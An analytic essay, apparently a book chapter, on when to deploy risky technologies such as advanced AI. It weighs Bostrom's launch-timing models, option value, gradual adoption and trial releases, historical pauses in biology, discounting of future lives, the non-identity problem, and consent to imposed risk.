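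The objection succeeds if danger rises as fast as safety research lowers it. Suppose research would cut the risk by 10 percent a year, but developers cancel the improvement by making the system more capable. After a year, the risk is still 50 percent. If people expect the next year's research to lower the risk even though the last year's didn't, they will again calculate a wait of nine and a half years, and they will do so every year. If the growing danger cancels only four-tenths of the improvement, the launch does happen, but after about 16 years.

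People who noticed the pattern would set k to zero, since the risk isn't falling. But under Bostrom's basic rule, they should then launch immediately at a 50 percent risk, while under the version with 3 percent discounting they should never launch. A better response is to stop making the system more capable while safety research continues, so that the risk can fall and the wait can end.

Bostrom describes two other ways in which a launch could keep being postponed. People may hesitate and put it off each time the date arrives. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with decades left to live, so each new group of leaders has its own reasons to delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the launch. Even with young and healthy leaders, the delay would still end if safety kept improving.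 Leaders with a yearly death rate of 0.3 percent would launch once the risk had fallen from 50 to about 2 percent. At k = 0.1 that takes 31 years, and most people now over 60 would die before then.

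## Learning about danger before it is too late to turn back

In Bostrom's models, waiting helps mainly because researchers use the time to make the system safer, although his safety tests also let people learn how risky it is. Learning alone can justify waiting, even if the technology stays just as dangerous. But the knowledge is useful only if people can still act on it, so the decision depends heavily on whether they could withdraw the technology after deploying it.

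### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the basic argument in two papers published in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered choices such as whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Claude Henry independently reached much the same conclusion and called it the "irreversibility effect". They showed that people will take an irreversible step too readily if they compare only its expected costs and benefits, because this leaves out *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Option value exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

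Suppose a technology would bring 10 units of benefit a decade if it is safe and do 30 units of harm a decade if it is not, the chance of harm is 20 percent, and only two decades matter. The expected net benefit in each decade is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so deploying the technology now and keeping it gives 4. If people instead wait a decade and learn whether it is safe, they get nothing in the first decade. In the second they deploy it only if it is safe, which gives an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is twice as good as deploying now, even though deploying now has a positive expected benefit. If people waited and learned nothing, they would get only 2, so the option value is 8 − 2 = 6.

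The answer changes if people can withdraw the technology, or if they have to use it to learn about it:

| | People learn the truth either way | People learn it only through use | Nobody learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, permanently | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deploy now, able to withdraw | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Wait a decade | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In this example, waiting is best only if deployment is permanent and the knowledge can be gained without deploying. Economists who have applied the argument to AI disagree mostly about whether those conditions hold.

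### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023; journal version 2024), assume that both conditions hold at least in part. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. They suggest schools as an example, since teachers might be unable to remove AI from their classrooms even after learning that it harms their pupils.

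A sector should switch when

gain in output this year > μ × λ × η × cost of being stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss from being stuck is the future output the old technology would have produced, plus the future damage, minus what the new technology still produces. In the main example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is one half. Their product is 0.005, so at first a sector should switch only if this year's gain exceeds 0.5 percent of the loss from being stuck.

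As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. The least harmful sectors therefore switch first, and the most harmful wait until a disaster looks very unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and they try two growth rates for the new one. Their formula gives these shares of sectors using the new technology:

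| Years from now | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, except in the first 22 years or so, when its lead over the old technology matters most. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the slower spread. Damage is proportional to productivity, so a technology that improves faster also becomes harmful faster, and being stuck with it does more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of that value.

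The size of the effect depends heavily on the model's discount rate of 4 percent. At that rate, a permanent yearly loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times its current size, and one that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times its current size. As the technology's growth rate approaches 4 percent a year, the best adoption date moves ever later in practically every sector. Above 4 percent the model has no solution, because the value of the future becomes infinite. Jones's example of 10 percent growth is far above that limit. The result also holds only in sectors where the damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. In other sectors, faster improvement can favour faster adoption. The figures of 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not useful as forecasts for AI.

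The mechanism is plausible, and it undermines the common assumption that a more promising technology always deserves a faster rollout. Companies would not follow the ideal path voluntarily, because they bear only part of the damage. They may even adopt the technology across sectors in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

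### What people can learn from quiet years

The gradual path relies on treating a lack of news as good news. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one produces a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. Imagine 1,000 worlds in this position, of which 100 have the dangerous kind. After ten years, disaster has struck about 63 of those 100. The other 37 are still quiet, as are the 900 safe worlds, so somebody living in a quiet world should put the chance of danger at 37 out of 937, or 3.9 percent. In general, after t quiet years,

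μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the starting probability. After 20 quiet years it falls to 1.5 percent.

Suppose a technology is dangerous in 100 of 1,000 equally likely worlds, but can cause a disaster only above a level of capability that it will not reach in the next ten years. During those years, no disaster will happen in either the dangerous worlds or the safe ones, so the chance that the technology is dangerous will still be 10 percent.

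People usually won't know whether the danger exists at the present level or only above the threshold. If the original 10 percent is split evenly between the two, ten years without incident lower the total to 7.1 percent, and nearly three-quarters of that is danger above the threshold. A good record is therefore least reassuring about the step people are considering next.

A steady rise in danger can have a similar effect. Suppose that a technology, if dangerous, has a hazard rate that starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every two years. Six years without a disaster lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 10 percent to 8.3 percent. But the chance of a disaster in the coming year rises from 0.12 to 0.76 percent, because the hazard rate grows much faster than confidence in the technology's safety. Similarly, learning lowers the tax that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend on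 using a new technology, while growing capability raises it. The tax eventually shrinks to zero only if λ is larger than the technology's growth rate.

Years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that more capable models will be safe. METR's reviewers thought limited capability was the main reason Anthropic's July 2026 models posed little risk. If they were right, those models' safe record doesn't help predict the safety of models without the same limits.

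Supporters of a pause face the same difficulty. If people stop below the threshold and only watch, they will know no more about the danger after ten years than at the start. They need research that can teach them about systems nobody has built yet, or tests that push existing systems well beyond ordinary use.

### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan of the risk-ceiling model) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He considers the opposite case, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. If nobody uses it, then the estimate of the danger never changes.

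When people can withdraw the technology, this is an argument for speed, since early use is partly an experiment. In the earlier example, with benefits of 10 and losses of 30, people who expect to learn nothing should deploy only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If a decade of use will reveal the truth, they should deploy at any chance up to 40 percent. At 40 percent they expect to lose 6 units in the first decade and gain 6 in the second, when they keep the technology only if it has proved safe. (A misplaced minus sign in Gans's stated rule would raise this limit to 67 percent, but his own payoffs give 40.)

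If people cannot withdraw the technology, learning through use favours a partial start. Irreversibility makes optimists more cautious, but it doesn't always rule out a start for pessimists. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of full scale at which people use the technology. With his payoffs, people who expected to learn nothing would deploy everywhere if the chance of harm were 20 percent and refuse altogether if it were 28 percent. People who expected to learn would start at two-thirds of full scale in the first case and 43 percent in the second.

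Drug companies and builders can discover many dangers before they sell anything, but harms that depend on how millions of people respond are much harder to find in advance. Gans points out that generative AI could discourage students by making their work hard to assess, or help them by giving each one personal tutoring, and a laboratory study may show only the immediate effects.

His argument is strongest for harms like these, and he says he is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. It cannot justify using a technology to find out whether the technology causes extinction. People can learn about that risk only from smaller failures that happen first.

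### Trying a technology on a few people

A trial release is a way to learn from use while limiting harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow full release or only a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. Their example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos so that the company could learn about the model's risks.

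Guerreiro and his co-authors assume that each additional user adds less than the one before to what a trial reveals. Suppose a trial on a million people would certainly produce useful information, and a smaller trial's chance of doing so is the square root of its share of that million. A trial on 10,000 people then has a 10 percent chance of producing useful information, and one on 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. Developers left to themselves would also run trials, but include too many people because they ignore much of the harm to others.

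The regulator could instead make developers pay for any harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this fails when developers are sincerely more optimistic than the regulator, because they don't expect to pay much. Taxing the expected harm in advance would work only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers could lower their taxes by pretending to be pessimistic. Limiting the number of users avoids this problem. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Their model supports much of that view, but it implies that developers should release to few people at first when the danger is very uncertain.

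The earlier example shows how valuable a small trial can be. Suppose deployment is permanent and people can learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it, but a decade's trial at 5 percent of full scale would tell them. If the technology proves harmful, people can't escape the harm from that 5 percent. The trial's expected total over two decades is 7.8, compared with 4 for full deployment and 2 for waiting.

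In the model by Guerreiro and his co-authors, a regulator should simply allow or forbid a release at once if it cannot be undone. That conclusion is too strong for a technology whose harm stays in proportion to its use, because the regulator can still decide about everyone outside the trial. It is more accurate for something that spreads by itself. If even the 5 percent trial of a harmful technology caused the full loss of 30 units a decade, the expected total would be −3.6, and people would do better never to try it. A trial therefore suits a tutoring program much better than a bacterium. An AI system resembles the tutoring program only while its developer can still find and switch off every copy.

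Trials may also miss harms that take years to develop, and their volunteers may not include the criminals who would later misuse the system. Guerreiro and his co-authors allow for the first problem by assuming that short-term effects are only a rough guide to long-term ones.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change or stop it easily, but they know little about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, businesses and habits have come to depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

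The *Collingridge dilemma* explains why the option value of waiting can be hard to realize. Simple examples of option value assume that people keep full control while they wait for information. But if developers keep improving a technology during the wait, knowledge of how to build it spreads and investors come to depend on it, even if nobody has formally deployed it. People may then lose control of the technology faster than they learn about its dangers.

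Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, that might mean keeping models on the developer's computers and making sure hospitals and power companies can operate without them. Gans adds that governments should fund alternative designs, so that people can switch if the leading design proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons locked the industry into designs that were not the best for safety or efficiency.

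The dilemma is worse for a technology with a threshold, because the main harm does not exist in the early years, so even a perfect observer could not see it. In *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that researchers who make genetic material more durable and better at escaping immune defences may increase the risk in steps too small to alarm a regulator until their work has crossed a dangerous threshold.

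### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have faced the dilemma at least twice while they could still choose not to proceed. In the early 1970s they learned to make *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They were worried partly because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut.

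The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, the precautions included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The meeting's guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and, according to the think tank ORF Middle East, the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

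This was a successful case of lab learning. In 1979 government researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules as such evidence accumulated, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. The wait delayed benefits like insulin only slightly, and the precautions let researchers study the danger without spreading it. The biologists were also lucky that the danger turned out to be small, which they could not have known in 1974.

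### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form and their DNA from one form. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. It could then spread through people, animals, crops and the wider environment.

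In December 2024, 38 scientists said in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that one of them, Kate Adamala, had previously worked toward mirror cells. Earlier enthusiasts had thought mirror organisms would be safe because they would hardly interact with other life. Lean and his co-authors describe how critics later realised that the same property could let the organisms multiply unchecked. Scientists reached this conclusion by analysis before anyone had built a mirror organism, so people can sometimes discover a serious danger without using the technology.

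The benefits people would give up also seem small. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the main practical use of mirror bacteria would be to make mirror molecules for medicine and research, and that chemists could probably make enough of these without the bacteria. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* puts more weight on the opportunities and notes that most discussion so far has been about the dangers.

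Small benefits make a long wait easy to justify. If the technology in the earlier example brought only 1 unit of benefit a decade instead of 10, people who expected to learn nothing should deploy it only if the chance of harm were below 3.2 percent, rather than 25 percent. Recombinant DNA promised important medicines and researchers could contain the experiments, which favoured a short pause and then careful use. AI combines large benefits, like those of recombinant DNA, with possible irreversible harm, so neither decision is a complete guide to it.

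Nobody had created a mirror organism as of the latest reports in 2026. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the journalist Tom Ireland (2026) found no research group known to be trying to make one, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts he cites think it would take another 10 to 30 years. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life is growing, since laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

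The call has also begun to affect government policy. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

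The American policy still allows most purely computational design, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. Other countries would also have to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. A commentary from Think Global Health argues that self-restraint by scientists is not enough, because it might be impossible to stop a determined person from using the technology if it became feasible.

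Researchers have not agreed where to stop on the way to a mirror organism. Mirror proteins and other mirror molecules are useful, partly because they tend to last longer in the body than ordinary ones. Some scientists would draw the line at mirror *ribosomes*, the structures that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Stopping earlier could block useful medicines, while banning only the finished organism would leave many laboratories with much of the knowledge needed to build one. Such a narrow ban would rely on control at the stage when Collingridge expected it to be weakest.

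## Which future people count, and for how much

In his 2026 calculations, Bostrom counts only people alive now. In Jones's first model, the best decision does not depend on how many people come later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that making technology safe matters far more than getting it soon.

The paper opens with an apparent argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an enormous reason to hurry.

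Extinction would be far worse, though, because it would cost the whole of that future. The argument for putting safety first has these premises:

1. A good life counts as much in the distant future as it does today, and it is better if more people have good lives.
2. Most future lives will be worth living.
3. Humanity could last for a very long time.
4. Delay costs only a small share of that time.
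5. Extinction costs all of it.

Suppose humanity could last a billion years after it develops some technology, with each year equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would remove 1 percent of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would preserve 1 percent of it on average, so the loss and the gain are equal. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million.

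This argument is for safety, so it supports delay only where delay makes humanity more likely to survive. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that faster progress sometimes lowers the total risk, the argument supports speed in those cases. Bostrom calls the premise that future lives will be worth living a weak (undemanding) assumption, because a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide decent lives. That is less obvious if a cruel government might control the technology. The other premises are more disputed.

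### Discounting future lives

Governments usually give future lives less weight than present ones. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that American agencies discount future costs and benefits, including lives saved, at rates between 2 and 7 percent a year.

At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, a harm 200 years from now counts for 1/1.03²⁰⁰, or about 1/370, of the same harm today. A disaster that kills a million people 200 years from now counts as much as one that kills 2,700 people today. At 7 percent, the same disaster counts for slightly more than one death today.

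Discounting at a constant 3 percent a year also reverses Bostrom's conclusion, though he says it can hold under some discounting. At that rate, a billion years of equal value are worth about 33 present years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of about four months instead of ten million years.

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons. People will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will do them less good. Money invested today can grow, and an expected benefit may never arrive. Unlike these reasons, *pure time discounting* implies that a death matters less merely because it happens later, since it gives less weight to welfare itself based on its date.

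In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an excerpt from his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares distance in time to distance in space. Someone who carelessly shoots an arrow into a faraway wood and wounds a stranger cannot use the distance as an excuse, and Parfit thinks a delay of centuries is no better an excuse. He also points out that at an annual discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

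Defenders of pure time discounting reply that without it, people today might have to sacrifice almost everything for the far larger number who come later. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought people may reasonably give extra weight to themselves and their own generation. Others add that a democratic government should respect its citizens' impatience.

The worry about sacrifice is serious, but a constant discount rate is a poor way to deal with it. Favouring one's own generation might justify giving all distant strangers less weight, but not giving strangers 400 years from now 370 times less weight than strangers 200 years from now. A direct limit on how much people must give up would address the worry without treating distant catastrophes as trivial.

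The chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is a better reason to discount future benefits. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has an 82 percent chance of lasting another 200 years. That justifies reducing the value of a benefit 200 years from now by 18 percent, while a 3 percent annual discount rate reduces it by 99.7 percent.

### When the choice decides who will exist

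Parfit also asked whether a choice made today can be bad for people in the distant future. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. The risky one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next century but involves burying nuclear waste where an earthquake might release it. The community picks the risky policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands.

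If the community had chosen the safe policy, those people would never have existed, which undercuts the natural objection that it made things worse for them. Everyone grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a few months later will have a different child. An energy policy changes where people work, whom they marry and when they have children. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the example of the British miners' strike of 1974, which affected the timing of thousands of conceptions because television closed down an hour early. Such changes spread with each generation. After a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.

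The people whom the radiation kills had lives worth living, and they would never have existed without the risky policy. The policy was therefore not worse for them, or for anyone else. Parfit called the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the *non-identity problem*. A decision to deploy or delay a technology as important as advanced AI would raise the same problem, because the decision would change who meets whom, and therefore who is born, at least as much as an energy policy would.

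Some distant harms do not raise the problem. Parfit contrasts the policy with the case of a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. Checking the tank would not have changed who was born, so the technician made things worse for the victims.

Some philosophers accept that the risky policy is not wrong, because they think a wrong must have a victim. Parfit considers this conclusion very implausible when a policy greatly lowers the quality of life for centuries.

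An appeal to rights works better, but only in some cases. Perhaps it is wrong to create people who have a right that nobody can fulfil. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when she had him, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. He would presumably have waived any right to a better start. Not everyone would do the same, so rights still give some reason to object. That reason is much weaker if later people are better off than we are but far worse off than the people who could have existed instead.

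Another reply is that radiation sickness harms people whatever the alternative was. Elizabeth Harman has defended a view of this kind, but *Identifying and Dissolving the Non-Identity Problem* (2008) rejects it in favour of a different solution. In Parfit's example, a surgeon who scars a patient's face to save her sight has harmed her, but the benefit justifies the harm. Defenders of this reply must therefore explain why a life worth living doesn't justify the harm of radiation sickness in the same way.

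Parfit preferred to compare the people who will live with those who could have lived instead. He argued that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one in which people are worse off is worse. He tested this on two medical programmes that would each prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the children they are carrying avoid the disability. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so they have different children, who do not have the disability. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, although only the first makes anyone better off than they would have been.

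If Parfit was right, the non-identity problem changes the explanation of why lasting damage is bad but does not make it any less bad. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he later suggested that existence itself can benefit people, which would let a broader kind of person-affecting view reach similar conclusions. Philosophers still disagree about the right explanation, but few of them would accept the problem as a justification for a government to leave its waste unguarded.

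### Why extinction is a different case

Parfit's principle doesn't apply to extinction, because extinction changes how many people ever live. In his earthquake example, we can compare the people who suffer with the healthier people who might have lived in their place, but after extinction there would be no people to compare with those who might have lived.

The victims of a near-term extinction are the people it kills. The generations that would have followed are not victims, because they never exist. To count their absence as a loss, one must believe that it is better for more happy people to exist. Bostrom's 2003 argument includes that belief in its first premise. Many people reject it, and the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people.

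Someone who agrees with Narveson can consistently oppose a technology that might leave all later generations under a permanent dictatorship, while objecting to extinction only because of the people it would kill. Their case for delay depends on which kind of existential catastrophe is more likely. The distinction matters much less on Bostrom's 2003 view, because either catastrophe would destroy most of the future's value.

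Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second was many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people. David Thorstad retells the example in *High risk, low reward* and lists reasons for this view that don't depend on the number of future lives, such as the end of art, science and everything people had hoped to finish.

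Public opinion doesn't settle which future people count, or for how much. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they told people to suppose future life would be much better than today's. Many people seem to care about future generations when reminded of them, but answers that change so much with the wording are weak evidence of a settled view.

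### How long the future is likely to be

Even if all future lives count equally, there may not be many of them. Thorstad accepts the main moral assumptions behind the argument from future generations but challenges its arithmetic. He shows that a high risk of extinction can make preventing extinction less valuable, because humanity would be unlikely to last long anyway.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each brings the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

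v × (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that to five. At 0.1 percent a century, doing the same would raise the value from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century however high the risk, because a higher risk gives people more danger to remove but leaves a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

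In Thorstad's model, lowering the risk from 20 to 19 percent this century is worth five years, because humanity can expect only about five centuries if it survives this one. Bostrom valued a one-point reduction at ten million years because he multiplied it by a billion-year future.

A larger figure requires the value of later centuries to grow or the danger to fall. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent:

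| Assumption about later centuries | Value in present centuries |
|---|---|
| Same value and same risk | 0.1 |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5 |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5 |
| Risk falls to 1% a century after two centuries | 1.6 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries | 160 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after ten centuries | 27 |
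| Risk falls to 0.01% after fifty centuries | 0.1 |

Reducing the danger in every future century would not help much by itself. Permanently cutting the risk per century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, would be worth just over half a century.

Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a version of the time-of-perils hypothesis in which the danger ends soon and later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of death every day. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so she should do a great deal to survive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does on the first day, so he might as well enjoy himself.

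Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall fast enough, but he leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period. Suppose AI is a single dangerous step followed by lasting safety, with a risk of 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. By his formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, would be worth as much as 200 centuries.

Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, and averaging over them favours Bostrom's position. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent a century and a 1 percent chance that humanity will last a billion years if it survives this century. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then adds about 100,000 years to humanity's expected future, almost all of which come from the unlikely case.

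Thorstad's result is still a good reply to anyone confident that extreme danger will continue for many centuries, but a much weaker one to someone who is unsure. That person has to decide how far to trust a calculation that depends on a small chance of an enormous future. Philosophers call excessive trust in such calculations *fanaticism*, but they have not agreed on a rule for avoiding it.

### When an earlier benefit lasts

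Bostrom's premise that delay loses a small share of the future depends on the assumption that delay doesn't change when humanity ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord examines this assumption by asking what would happen if all progress, including in science, wealth and moral attitudes, suddenly moved a year ahead.

Suppose the future consists of five periods in which the quality of life rises from 1 to 5. The table shows what happens if all progress comes one period earlier, as in Ord's argument, or one period later:

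| | End date stays fixed | End date moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 |
| One period earlier | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 |
| One period later | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 16 |

If an outside event such as the death of the sun ends humanity, faster progress brings a large and lasting gain, because it replaces a period at today's quality with an extra one at the highest quality. If people's own inventions end humanity, faster progress also makes the end come sooner, so humanity passes through the same stages except for the one it skipped. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

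Delay then has some value even if nobody uses the time to make anything safer, because people get more time before the end. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, delay is a loss because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it.

Ord does not claim that progress is bad. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present, advancing progress is worthwhile on average as long as there is at least a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed. He thinks this defence of progress is promising, but says that advocates of progress have rarely considered the question.

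He also describes a case between the two, state risk, in which progress that jumps ahead by a year skips a year of today's danger, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed. If a technology is certain to destroy humanity soon after somebody invents it, jumping ahead would only make the invention happen sooner.

A pure time discount can hide the problem by making the earlier benefits count for more than the years lost at the end. Ord finds this defence of progress troubling because it relies on giving little weight to the people who live last.

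### What people now alive have reason to pay for

Shulman and Thornley try to avoid these disputes by showing that present people's own interests justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and an interview with him, they calculate about a 17 percent chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one within a century, or 1.85 percent within a decade. By these estimates, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

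They propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on measures that include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most about $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

The calculation assumes that the package lowers the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

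The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is the two authors' judgement. If only living Americans count, the package must lower the risk by at least 0.08 points for its benefits to cover its cost, so the margin is small on these assumptions. However, the other assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a higher value of life, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

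Martin and Pindyck (2015) warn that a society facing several catastrophes should not always avert them all, even if averting each one would be worthwhile on its own. This warning matters most for very expensive programmes, but this package would cost less than 0.15 percent of American GDP a year.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on the overwhelming value of future generations. Voters would reject such a policy, which could require heavy taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and regulation so cautious that people miss cures for their diseases. They also argue that it would reduce existential risk only slightly more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because governments following that analysis would already have taken the most effective measures.

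Their conclusion may seem to conflict with Bostrom's 2026 results, in which concern for people now alive often favours an early launch. But spending money on safety research doesn't require anyone to wait for a cure, whereas delay does. Suppose that launching an AI today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would have to lower that risk by at least these amounts:

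| Who counts | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone in a billion-year future, equally | Under one in a billion |
| Everyone in that future, discounted at 3% a year | 2.4 percentage points |
| Only people now alive, without discounting | 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points |

The first two rows assume that nearly all the value comes after the launch. The last row uses Bostrom's 2026 rule, first with the world's actual death rate and then with the higher rate he assumes. On these numbers, a planner who counts every future generation but discounts at 3 percent is less willing to wait than one who ignores future generations.

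Shulman and Thornley claim that the two approaches to policy would reduce risk by nearly the same amount. This is plausible for vaccines and laboratory safety, but much less so for deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology, where Binder's rule for maximising humanity's chance of survival can recommend waiting 30 years longer than Bostrom's rule for people now alive.

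## Imposing risk on people who cannot consent

Deploying AI may be wrong even if it raises everyone's life expectancy, because the people it endangers never agreed to the risk. Doctors must get a patient's consent even for an operation that will probably help. AI companies have asked almost nobody for consent, and young children and people not yet born cannot give it.

Häggström (2025), the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's 2026 calculations, opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a hypothetical taxi ride. You are travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, and you would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

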